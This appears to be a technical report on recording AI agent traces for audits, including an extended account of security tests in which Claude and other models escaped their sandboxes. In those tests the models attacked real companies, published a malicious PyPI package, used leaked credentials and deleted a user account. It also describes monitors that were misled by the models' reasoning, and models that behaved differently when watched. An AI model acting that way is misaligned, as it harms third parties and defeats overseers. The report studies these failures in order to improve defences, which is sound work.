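The objection is right about what the stored fact means. The trace supports Wrote(c1, "I need the order number"), but the policy depends on Purpose(c1, complaint). Treating the first as the second repeats the mistake of treating a tool author's label as the tool's real effect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes the chain of thought as an intermediate representation that the model learned as a means of producing its output. The text must contain some of the actual reasoning when the model can't solve a problem without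 writing, but it need not contain any when the decision is easy.

Evidence can still be strong without being conclusive. Suppose that one in ten history lookups is for advertising, that the model mentions advertising in 60% of those cases, and that it also mentions it in 1% of the others. If the text mentions advertising, the probability of a forbidden purpose rises from 10% to

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 87%.

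If the text doesn't mention a forbidden purpose, the probability falls only to about 4%. A written admission therefore gives an auditor much stronger evidence than an innocent explanation does, and the difference grows if models mention forbidden purposes less often.

That could happen if developers reward models for reasoning that looks good. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the chain of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability in its analyses, but it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It aims to avoid such grading because it expects that enough of this pressure would make the chain of thought less reliable.

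*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever among others, accepts that monitors that read the chain of thought will miss some misbehaviour. It recommends using such monitors alongside other safety methods.

### Keeping the raw reasoning under restricted access

An operator who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can store the model's reasoning directly. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the company's open-weight models expose their raw reasoning. OpenAI advises against showing this reasoning to end users but suggests that it may help researchers. An operator could keep it in a separate store that only auditors can open.

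An operator using a closed model can at least keep the encrypted copy of the reasoning. Anthropic can decrypt it, and AWS explains that the signature also verifies that Claude wrote the block. The copy would be good evidence in a dispute because the operator couldn't have forged it, and the provider could decrypt it for an auditor without releasing the text more widely. None of the documentation describes such a service. McCanna writes that access to the full thinking output requires an enterprise agreement, which suggests that some customers can negotiate for it.

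Storing the raw reasoning text raises the same privacy problem as storing memory files, because the text may repeat anything the model has read. Auditors also can't use it to examine reasoning that the model never wrote down. And if the provider later trains models to write reasoning that pleases auditors, the stored text will become less reliable as evidence.

### Running the agent again with one input changed

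Some questions about an agent's reasons are about whether an input influenced its decisions. A tester can answer these without the chain of thought, using the same method that tests for non-interference. To find out whether age affects a hiring agent's decisions, the tester changes only the applicant's age and compares the outcomes of many runs. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) also changes inputs, in twelve tasks, but does so to measure how well monitors can read a model's chain of thought.

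Suppose the agent rejects the applicant in 30 of 100 runs when the age is 34 and in 48 of 100 when it is 61. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 31. Age very probably affects the decision, but the tester would need four times as many runs to halve the interval.

These reruns show a tendency, but an auditor may need to judge a single decision. If the true rejection rates were 30% and 48%, age made the difference in at least 18 of every 48 rejections of the older applicant, or about 38%. No number of reruns can show whether a particular rejection was one of them. The results are enough for a company to decide whether to keep using the agent, but they may not give the applicant an answer about their own rejection.

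In the kettle example, the tester could add the order number to Ana's message. If the agent then almost never opened the history, it had probably been looking for the number in most of the earlier runs. If it opened the history as often as before, something else caused this, perhaps advertising or habit. Removing any mention of advertising from the system prompt would help distinguish the two.

A fair rerun needs the same model version, the complete input and stored replies from the tools, so that it doesn't repeat real actions such as issuing a refund. The changed input must also be internally consistent. An application from a 34-year-old who finished school in 1983 tests how the agent handles contradictory information as much as how it treats age. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, so a model that detects that the rerun is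 a test may not repeat what it did in real use.

### Measuring inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property from a model's internal activations, such as whether the model is about to break a rule, so it can work even when the model has written nothing. The training method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* improved the predictions of both text-reading monitors and probes, which suggests that the two kinds of evidence are related.

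Only someone with access to the model's weights can use a probe, which for a closed model means the provider. The provider can take the measurement during the run or recompute the activations later. Recomputing them requires every token the model processed, including its own reasoning, so it is impossible if nobody kept the reasoning.

Training a probe to recognise advertising as a purpose requires examples in which the purpose is known. Researchers can produce them by instructing a model to look for products to advertise, but a model that starts doing so without instructions may have different activations. The probe might also respond to the idea of advertising itself, which would be present in run A too if the system prompt forbids it. A stored score is therefore only one more piece of evidence about the purpose. To test whether the idea led to the lookup, researchers could weaken the model's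 internal representation of it and see how often the agent still opens the history. Anthropic did the reverse with the Golden Gate Bridge, strengthening the model's representation of it.

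## Security tests that were connected to the real internet

Breaking into somebody's computer is normally a violation, whatever the agent's reasons, but in a security test it may be the task. AI companies use "capture-the-flag" exercises to measure how well their models can hack. The model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve secret information, the flag, from another machine. The testers own that machine, so the attack harms nobody.

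In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its security tests had a live internet connection. According to the prompts, the Claude models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the models entered the systems of real organisations. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An outside company, Irregular, had built all the test environments.

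| Model | What it did | When Anthropic found it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded user data and deleted a user account | 24 July | Transcripts |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software; 15 outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database | 24 July | Transcripts |
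| Internal research model | Lost its target, tried to enter several unrelated systems and got into one, then recognised a real company and stopped | 24 July | Transcripts |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable, tried eight times to abandon the task, then entered an outside machine and read one person's personal information | August | Transcripts |

### How the incidents came to light

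On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic started on 23 July to review its own transcripts, which are traces that include the model's reasoning. It went through 141,006 runs and had identified three incidents by the next day.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection until then, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). No victim had complained. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the activity. PyPI's security systems had removed the package within an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone to the test.

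The fourth incident happened in January but turned up only in August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. The first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic says it relied on AI agents for that search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. If each run had included a correct record of its network connection, a simple query would have listed the runs to read.

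Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first searched them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

Some network logs seem to have existed too, because Anthropic writes that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Neither company says it found an incident through these logs.

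Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that models from several of its customers had targeted the same real website that Opus 4.7 had. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and Google has confirmed similar cases.

### One call, two possible targets

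Suppose that testers invent a company called Acme and give an agent the task of breaking into it. The trace might hold these rows:

```
Message(m1, operator,
    "You have no internet access. Find the flag at Acme").
ToolCall(c1, log_in, "host=app.acme.example").
ToolResult(r1, c1, "welcome").
```

In run A, the name app.acme.example leads to a machine that the testers set up. In run B, it leads over the open internet to a real company that happens to be called Acme. The login is permitted in run A and forbidden in run B, but the rows are the same. The policy is easy to write:

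```
Deny(c) :- AttackOn(c, h), not Permitted(h).
```

Permitted is a domain fact, like FORGE's file classifications, and it has to identify the machine that answered. If the testers entered Permitted("app.acme.example") because they thought they had invented the name, the rule would allow both runs.

If there are no Permitted facts, the closed-world assumption makes the rule deny every attack, including the one the testers want. The four incidents were close to this case, because Anthropic reports that none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

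According to Irregular, however, the instructions in the Opus 4.7 test did include the target's internal addresses. The two accounts are compatible, since a prompt can include a target's addresses without prohibiting attacks on other addresses. An auditor could have entered the target's addresses as Permitted facts and flagged attacks on anything else. This rule would probably have caught all four Opus 4.7 runs from the trace alone, so the failure was partly that nobody had written it.

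### What the clues could support

The transcripts also contained many signs that the internet was real, and the models tended to discount them. Anthropic showed each tool output from the Mythos 5 run to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding conversation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to have come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated an output as a sign of the real internet in its reasoning only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. The research model spent part of its run testing whether the internet was real. Copies of it judged 66% of the evidence from that part to be real, while the model had accepted only 31% at the time.

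In July, Anthropic wrote that the models believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said. The policy concerns acts, so the break-ins were violations whatever the models believed.

A rule could use the contradiction between the prompt and the outputs:

```
Inspect(r) :- ToldNoInternet(r), CallIn(c, r), LooksReal(c).
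```

This would have given the testers a reason to check the connection before Mythos 5 published the package that outside machines installed. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package roughly 1,400 actions later.

But LooksReal is a judgement and can be wrong. The 79% comes from a run that was on the real internet. Anthropic gives no such figure for sealed simulations, which are made realistic on purpose. If the judge mistook 5% of simulated outputs for real ones, independently of each other, a sealed run with 100 outputs would have a 99% chance of a false alarm. Requiring that half of a run's outputs look real would avoid most false alarms, but it would miss the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, in which the model spent about 1,800 of its 2,074 actions on the intended target before it found the real company.

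Real systems can also look fake. The research model judged some replies too fast for a real connection, and it failed to find a well-known public storage site in the expected place.

Security certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, are a better clue. A simulation can copy a real site's certificate but normally lacks the secret key that goes with it. If the harness checked both and recorded the result, the trace would contain strong evidence that the real site had answered.

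Even that evidence would not settle whether the attack violated the policy, because a real company can agree to take part in a test. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and assumed that the target was part of the exercise. When Anthropic later asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, and 25% to an unrelated one. If there had been such an arrangement, the attack would have been permitted, but the company's servers could have sent exactly the same replies, leaving an identical trace. The agreement would be in a contract or an email between the testers and the company, so studying the tool outputs more closely cannot show whether anyone made it.

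A careful reader of the full Mythos 5 transcript can be confident that the model was on the real internet, because hardly anyone could build a simulation that produced the whole transcript. A single login is weaker evidence, since it can leave the same rows whether the internet is real or simulated. Anthropic's review identified the incidents from transcripts.

### Monitors tested on the transcripts

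Software that detects hacking is of little use for this policy, because permitted runs also contain hacking. Anthropic tested the classifiers that block cyberattacks in its released model Claude Fable 5 on three of the incidents. The classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns, many of them from before the models reached the internet. The classifiers would have stopped the incidents, but also the legitimate exercises, so Anthropic switches them off for these tests.

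A monitor that reads transcripts after a run did worse on Mythos 5, flagging about 1% of its actions. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcripts, the flag rate rose to about 50%. The recorded calls and results therefore contained useful evidence that the monitor had wrongly disregarded.

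With the research model, the same monitor flagged only the model's own remarks about the harm it had caused, and none of the tool calls or results. Anthropic suggests that the harm may be "hard to determine from the transcript alone". The permission system in Claude Code, tested on the same incident, would have blocked only 7% of the model's actions, compared with 66% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says this is because the run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. Scanning and entering neighbouring machines is normal in such exercises, and information about who owned the machines was missing.

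### Storing the network configuration as facts

The harness could store the network configuration when a run starts, but it has to describe the actual network. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access. If the harness had copied their plan into the trace, it would have stored a false fact. The facts should come from the equipment that routes the traffic:

```
Told(run1, no_internet).
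Route(run1, machine3, internet).

Misconfigured(r) :- Told(r, no_internet), Route(r, m, internet).
```

The rule needs no action by the agent, so the harness can evaluate it before the run begins and refuse to start.

### A connectivity check before the run

A check is more direct. A program inside the test environment tries to reach a known outside address, and the harness records whether it succeeded. The difficulty is where to run it, since the models got out in different ways:

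- **Opus 4.7** had direct internet access from its own container, so a check there would have found the problem.
- **The research model and the early Opus 4.6** reached the internet by a path that ran through the target machines. A check from the agent's own machine could have found nothing wrong.
- **Mythos 5** used credentials that it found during the task, so even a check from every machine might have missed the connection unless it also tried the accounts stored there.

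*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Testers are also asked to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This may reveal escape routes that a fixed checklist misses, though a failed attempt doesn't prove that none exist.

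### Logging traffic at the edge of the test network

If traffic reaches the internet through a target, a record of system calls on the agent's machine would show only a connection to that target. A log at the boundary between the test network and the internet covers traffic from every machine, but it must also record which run the traffic belongs to. This is easiest if each run has its own network.

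In a sealed test, the only outside connection that the environment needs is the one to the model's own API. The rule is then very simple:

```
Escape(r) :- Outbound(r, h), not ModelAPI(h).
```

Irregular argues that monitoring logs is hard. Tests produce enormous amounts of traffic, most of it looks suspicious because the models are supposed to attack things, and the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. This is a good argument against monitors that judge what the traffic contains, but the rule above checks only where the traffic goes, so permitted attacks inside the test network never trigger it.

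Escapes are so rare that reviewing a sample of runs is also likely to miss them. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran its automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. If 1 run in 10,000 contains an escape, a random sample of 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of including one. A rule on destinations can instead cover every run with little extra work.

### A register of permitted targets

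Some security tests need internet access. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may be a poor measure of what they could do with a model. Because these tests need an open connection, knowing that the connection was open does not show that a violation occurred.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access when it ran a security test on Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. All 43 runs had internet access, so knowing that a run was connected could not identify it as one of the nine.

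The testers therefore also need a register of what the agent may attack. It should list machine addresses and the times during which each is in scope:

```
Deny(c) :- AttackOn(c, a, t), not Permitted(a, t).
```

The rule takes the address *a* from the traffic log so that a shared name cannot cause an error. The time *t* matters because targets change and names can change owners. The research model's target was set to run for only 24 hours, and the model started looking elsewhere after the environment shut the target down. Irregular normally checks that an invented company name is not in use, but it overlooked a little-known website with the name it had chosen. It now plans to repeat the check before each run because people constantly register new names.

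The register would sometimes need to list permitted actions as well as addresses. For example, an exercise might allow an agent to install packages from PyPI but not to publish them, and both actions go to the same service. The harness would then have to record which action the agent took.

### Giving the fact to the agent

Giving the models the same facts might have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added one line to a tool's output identifying the host as live on the public internet. In these replays, the model never went ahead by the original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

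A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task worked less reliably. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A list of permitted targets in the opening prompt could easily lose its effect over a run of a thousand actions, so the harness should still check each call.

Anthropic now recommends that prompts state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, the claim becomes false, and a model that believes it may mistake a real company for part of the exercise. The instruction still applies, and an auditor can check the traffic log to see whether the model followed it.

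## What would have to be recorded in each case

In all six cases, an investigator can find the missing record by comparing a violating run with a permitted run that leaves the same trace, and checking every component involved for a difference in state. Only a record made at a component whose state differs can distinguish the two runs.

With the altered email tool, the runs differ inside the tool's process, where the request has an extra field, and at the mail service, which delivers to two people instead of one. The missing record could come from either place, but the mail service is the better choice because the attacker wrote the tool.

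The same comparison gives these results for the six cases:

| Case | Missing fact | Why the trace lacked it | Where the fact existed | Least addition | Who records it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that uploaded keys | Files the script opened, hosts it contacted | No such relation | The operating system | Those system calls, linked to the tool call | The machine's operator | The bytes sent |
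| Email tool with hidden copies | The real recipients | No such relation | The tool's request; the mail service's log | Delivery rows, joined by message identifier | The mail service | Copies sent by another route |
| Copilot's audit log | Names of files read | The relation existed but the row went unfilled | The service that passed the text to the model | One row whenever a file's text reaches the model | Microsoft | Unlogged reads from before the fix |
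| Changed system prompt | The prompt in each model call, and its approval | No such relation, or an optional field left off | The code that builds the input; the review system | A hash per call, the stored texts, a list of approved versions | Whoever sends the final input | Whether the prompt caused a given reply |
| Withheld reasoning | The purpose of an action | No field, or a field without readable text | The provider's copy of the reasoning, or only the model's activations | The raw reasoning, under restricted access | The provider, or the operator of an open-weight model | Reasons the model never wrote down |
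| Security test on the real internet | Which machine answered, and whether it was in scope | No such relation | Network equipment; the testers' agreements | Outbound traffic for each run, a register of targets | The test's operator | What a permitted outside service did |

### The recorder belongs where the effect happens

A harness records what the agent asks for and what comes back. The upload, the hidden email and the break-ins took effect beyond that exchange, so the record has to come from the operating system, the mail service or the edge of the test network. Similarly, Copilot's log apparently took its file names from the finished answer, although the read happened when a service gave the model a file's text.

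Some of the missing facts are not effects of the agent's actions. A prompt comes before the action, so it should be recorded at the last step before the input reaches the model. A purpose exists inside the model, if anywhere, so a record of it would have to come from there. Permission to attack a company's machines is an agreement between people, so someone has to write it down.

A single incident may have to be logged in two places. Bühler and colleagues recount a case, disclosed by OpenAI in September 2026, in which several agents building a spreadsheet together had been told to use only local files. Because of a technical fault, no agent could open the files that the others had made, so they exchanged the spreadsheet over a public file-hosting site. A log of outbound traffic would show the upload that broke this rule. To find out why it happened, an auditor would also want a record of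 the failed attempts to open files, which only the operating system can provide.

The new record also needs a link to the agent's call. The link can be exact, such as the mail service's message identifier, or inferred from process trees, file labels or timing.

### State before and after each call

If nobody can instrument the system where an effect happens, but a program can query its current state, the harness can take a snapshot of that state before and after each call.

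Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, use records of this kind to work out what tools do. Their aim is to show an agent only the tool that it needs next, which requires knowing what each tool needs beforehand and what it produces. Each record has the form

(s_before, t, args, status, o, s_after),

that is, the state before the call, the tool, its arguments, whether it succeeded, its output and the state afterwards. The difference between the two states shows the tool's effects. A failed call can hint at a missing precondition, though the experiments mostly used successful ones.

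The state difference can reveal effects that the documentation leaves out. Several models concluded from the description of a calendar search that it produces a list of events, but the next tool in the workflow needed the identifier of one event. The filter offered the correct next tool in 84.1% of 283 steps when Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the effects from documentation, and in every step with the state records.

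The perfect score is less surprising given that the 100 tools were synthetic and the benchmark generated the states in the same fixed vocabulary as the correct answers. In a real service, someone has to choose which variables a snapshot includes, and the snapshot can't show changes in any others. In the postmark-mcp case, it would have had to include the contents of a stranger's mailbox, because that is what changed.

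For the shop's refunds, the natural variable to record is the total refunded on an order. In run B, a staff member had already refunded 50 on order o1 through the web form, so snapshots before and after the agent's refund of 80 would show 50 and 130. The second total exceeds the order's cost of 100, which makes the violation visible. The form never writes to the trace, but the snapshots still capture the staff member's refund because the total includes every refund, however it was made.

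A less convenient sequence of events shows the limits. The agent again calls the tool to refund 80:

| Time | Event | Total refunded on o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The harness takes the first snapshot | 0 |
| 10:01 | The tool reads the customer's saved card number | 0 |
| 10:02 | The tool refunds 80 | 80 |
| 10:03 | Because of a fault, the tool refunds 80 again | 160 |
| 10:04 | The tool cancels the second refund | 80 |
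| 10:05 | A staff member refunds 15 through the web form | 95 |
| 10:06 | The harness takes the second snapshot | 95 |

The facts and two possible rules are:

```
Price(o1, 100).
Amount(c1, 80).
Before(c1, o1, 0).
After(c1, o1, 95).

OverPrice(c)   :- After(c, o, n), Price(o, p), n > p.
Unexplained(c) :- Before(c, o, b), After(c, o, n), Amount(c, a),
                  n != b + a.
```

OverPrice derives nothing, although the total was 160 for a minute. Unexplained derives c1, because a refund of 80 should have left the total at 80. The auditor can conclude from this that something else added 15, but not whether the tool or another person did it. If the staff member had cancelled the 15 before 10:06, the snapshots would have matched an ordinary refund.

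Snapshots can't show that the agent read the card number, however often the harness takes them, because reading doesn't change the state. Bühler and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons of agents' tool calls for ignoring reads for this reason, and point out that reading a folder of private keys can still break a rule.

The payment system's ledger, with one row for each refund and cancellation and the name of whoever made it, would be enough to check everything here except the read. If a service reports only its current state, the fallback is to record snapshots of that state.

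A harness can use the snapshot after one call as the snapshot before the next, so a run of 200 calls needs 201 snapshots instead of 400. But any change that somebody else makes between two calls will then look like part of the later call.

### Holding effects back until the whole task is checked

Snapshots reveal a violation only after the call. Cordon, the runtime by Chen and colleagues, delays the effects instead. Their example is an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain an API key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the message may carry the key out. Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction:

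1. It intercepts each tool call and assigns it to the task.
2. File changes go into a separate copy of the workspace. The agent sees them there, but nobody else does.
3. Messages and other outside actions go into an outbox and wait.
4. For every result, file change and waiting message, Cordon records which earlier results it drew on.
5. At the end, it checks all of this together against the policy. It then makes the file changes permanent and releases the messages, or discards both. It can also ask a person to approve a specific action.

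Waiting lets Cordon check effects that the command doesn't show. In one test, the agent ran a routine-looking helper command that appended data to an SSH configuration file. The tool call named only the helper, but the write appeared in the workspace copy, and Cordon blocked it before it reached the real file.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, one for each combination of nine kinds of existing defence and five kinds of risk. The risks were writing directly to a sensitive file, writing to one through a command, sending out a secret from the session, sending out data derived from a secret, and deleting many files at once.

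| System | Stopped before taking effect | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Earlier kinds of defence | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The authors wrote the workflows themselves to exhibit the gap that Cordon fills, namely violations that appear only across several steps. The result of 45 out of 45 therefore shows that Cordon handles the kind of case it was designed for, but it can't be used to estimate how many violations Cordon would stop in ordinary use, where the mix of risks is different and some effects bypass the runtime. Even if the 45 violations were a random sample of real ones, stopping all of them would be compatible with a miss rate of about 6%.

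Chen and colleagues built adapters to imitate each kind of earlier defence, and tested each kind only on its own five workflows. An operator who combined several defences might therefore stop more than 14. The baselines they describe also don't include a monitor like FORGE, which tracks dependencies between calls. FORGE's taint rules could in principle catch the leaked API key, so the comparison doesn't show how much of Cordon's advantage comes from holding effects back.

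Chen and colleagues also ran the agent on two sets of harmless tasks, because a runtime that blocked everything would score 45 out of 45 too. The agent completed 90.0% of the tasks in one set with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and it completed all of the tasks in the other set either way.

Discarding changes works only if the runtime has tracked all of them. In 15 trials of recovery from scripted failures, Cordon restored the workspace every time, and the agent could continue. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences because Git doesn't track every file, and the agent could never continue. When Git's clean-up command was added, the agent could continue in 12 of 15 trials. The remaining failures involved file permissions, which Git had not fully restored.

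Cordon's snapshots have gaps too. To stay small, they skip folders that change often, including .git, which holds a project's Git settings. The backdoor that AgentSpy's rules missed was a change to those settings, so Cordon's snapshots wouldn't record it either. The change might never reach the real project, though, because the command runs on a copy.

Of the six cases, Cordon would probably help most with the script that uploaded keys, because it blocks network access for commands by default. It would do little about the email tool, because the message to Ana held in the outbox would pass the check, and the tool would add the hidden recipient after the message was released. Chen and colleagues accept that tools with unobservable side effects may fall outside Cordon's protection.

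### Who writes the log

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ring-0 by Default* that an operating system's kernel writes its audit trail, whereas an agent writes its own transcript to files that its own tools can modify. Even an agent that isn't hostile can delete its log with a careless clean-up command.

The same caution applies to tools. The postmark-mcp log omitted the hidden recipient because the attacker also wrote the logging code. A useful test is whether the party under suspicion could change or prevent the record. The tool's author could not change the delivery log, and could keep the copy out of it only by sending the copy some other way.

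The records' independence from the agent can also depend on when they are copied off its machine. AgentSpy copies its records out of the virtual machine after the agent has finished, so until then they share a machine with the agent. Sending each row to another computer as soon as it is written would protect the rows already sent, even if the agent later took control of the machine.

### Coverage facts and the answer "unknown"

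Better recorders still have gaps. They miss events that happen before they are installed, while they are down after a crash, or on channels they don't cover. Under the closed-world assumption, each gap counts as proof that nothing happened.

The remedy proposed here is inferred from the six cases, and none of the systems above implements it in this form. The trace would include coverage facts, which list the channels a recorder observed and the period it observed them. When the trace shows no event, a rule could then return "did not happen" only if a recorder covered that channel and period, and "unknown" otherwise.

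The idea builds on the three-valued logs of Garg and colleagues, who prove that if a log is complete up to some moment, their method detects any breach of a "must never" rule as early as possible. Coverage facts would state, for each channel, where that condition holds.

Suppose that a customer placed order o1 on day 3 and the agent refunded 80 on day 9. The shop connected its web form to the trace on day 6:

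```
Placed(o1, 3).
Refund(c1, o1, 9).

Channel(agent_tool).     Observed(agent_tool, 1, 31).
Channel(web_form).       Observed(web_form, 6, 31).

For each refund case, the record would have to include when the order was placed, when the refund was made, and when observation of each channel started and ended. A channel is covered for that case if a single observation period began no later than the order and ended no earlier than the refund. The case has a gap if any channel is not covered.

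Violation(c)  :- Refund(c, o, t), Price(o, p), Total(o, t, n), n > p.
Unknown(c)    :- Gap(c), not Violation(c).
Complies(c)   :- Refund(c, o, t), not Gap(c), not Violation(c).
```

Total(o, t, n) means that the recorded refunds on order o up to day t add up to n. Pure Datalog has no sum operation, but many Datalog engines provide one.

The engine derives the verdict as follows:

1. Recording of the agent's tool began on day 1, before the order, so Covered(c1, agent_tool) holds.
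2. Recording of the web form began on day 6, after the order, so Covered(c1, web_form) fails and Gap(c1) holds.
3. The recorded total is 80, below the price of 100, so the engine doesn't derive Violation(c1).
4. Unknown(c1) follows.

Run A and run B both get this verdict because their facts are still the same. The verdict is correct for both, and the auditor can see from the facts that they should look up any refunds on o1 through the form before day 6. If the shop had connected the form on day 1, run B would include the earlier refund, and the engine would derive Violation(c1) for run B and Complies(c1) for run A.

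When the recorded refunds alone exceed the price, the rules report a violation even if there is a gap in the recording. This is safe only if nobody can cancel a refund. Otherwise the gap might hide a cancellation, and the rule for Violation should also require full coverage. The rule for Covered assumes one unbroken recording period. If a recorder restarted without missing anything, the harness should merge the two periods before applying that rule.

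A verdict of "unknown" isn't enough when a monitor has to decide before the refund goes out. The monitor could block the refund, refer it to a person, or query the payment system for the current total. The query is usually the best choice if the system allows it.

Coverage facts should come from the recorder, not from a plan of what it should record. AgentSpy, for example, starts recording after the last preparation step and stops before it collects the results. Its coverage fact should include its start and stop times, so that nobody treats the lack of recorded events during installation as evidence that nothing happened. A recorder that numbers its events can also detect when events are lost and end its coverage period at that point.

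A false coverage fact is worse than none, because it turns an "unknown" verdict into a wrong "complies". Copilot's log had something close to this, since Microsoft defined the accessed-files field as covering every resource Copilot had used, which was untrue for some requests. It would be safer to declare coverage only for periods in which regular test reads appeared in the log.

The list of channels has the same weakness, because the shop can't list a web form that everyone has forgotten. But coverage facts at least put the assumption in a short list that a colleague can read and correct.

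### What the extra records cost

The storage needed depends mostly on the level of detail recorded. Zheng and colleagues used AgentSight to monitor a team of six coding agents, and it recorded 3,153 events even after merging related ones. At an assumed 200 bytes each, that is about 0.6 megabytes per run, which becomes substantial over millions of runs.

Some of the most useful facts take little storage. If one row per run recorded whether the network was open, and each row took an assumed 100 bytes, the rows for all 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched after its security tests would take about 48 gigabytes.

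The price can also depend on the vendor. Microsoft includes audit records for its own Copilots in its standard service but charges by the record for AI applications from other companies, and keeps those records for 180 days. The per-record charge gives companies that use those applications a reason to log less.

Recording system calls slowed agents only slightly in the published tests, but Bühler and colleagues calculate that confirming the differences they observed would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition, depending on the task.

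Holding effects back adds more overhead. On the 45 risky workflows, Cordon raised the mean task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a person approved every flagged action, and lowered it to 23.6 seconds when the person rejected them, because rejected tasks ended early. Cordon's own processing, excluding the wait for approval, took up 22% to 23% of the running time. For the harmless tasks, which have no unsafe runs to cut short, Chen and colleagues report only success rates, so the slowdown in ordinary use is unclear. Commands also take longer to start in a large workspace, because Cordon copies it first.

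Delaying the effects may matter more than delaying the agent. In the outage example, the message to the team waits in the outbox until the task ends, while the outage continues. An operator would want to release urgent messages early, but those would then go out before the whole task could be checked.

A recorder that captures requests before encryption also captures any personal data, passwords and keys in them. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) advises users of the email tool to replace any credentials they sent through it. A log with the full text of every email would gather the same credentials in one place, where a thief could take them. None of the studies of these recorders counts the secrets they capture.

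Checking a rule often doesn't require recording the content. For example, an email's recipients are enough to find a hidden copy. Cordon stores hashes of what commands print. SkillDetonate, a testing tool described by Bühler and colleagues, gives the agent placeholders instead of the contents of sensitive files and tracks where data derived from them goes. This exposes a leak without risking a real secret, but it suits tests better than daily work, since an agent can't log in with a placeholder.

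Records can also create legal duties. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if the log shows Copilot opened certain files for a user, the other side in a lawsuit may demand them as possibly relevant. Copilot may have opened some of them only briefly during a search. A company should therefore decide in advance how long to keep each kind of record, since keeping records for less time reduces this exposure but also limits later audits.

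An operator can't install a recorder inside a service that someone else owns, such as a mail provider or a bank. The provider decides what to log, how long to keep it and who may read it. Snapshots avoid this dependence only in part, because the operator needs permission to query the service. Two queries per call could also triple the number of requests the service receives. A key that gives access to a delivery log is sensitive too, because it may also give access to emails that have nothing to do with the agent.

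A better record can't reverse an effect that has already reached someone else's system. Cordon can restore its own copy of a file but can't recall a message. After a crash, it resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't go through. Otherwise it stores the destination and the last known status so a person can check with the service.
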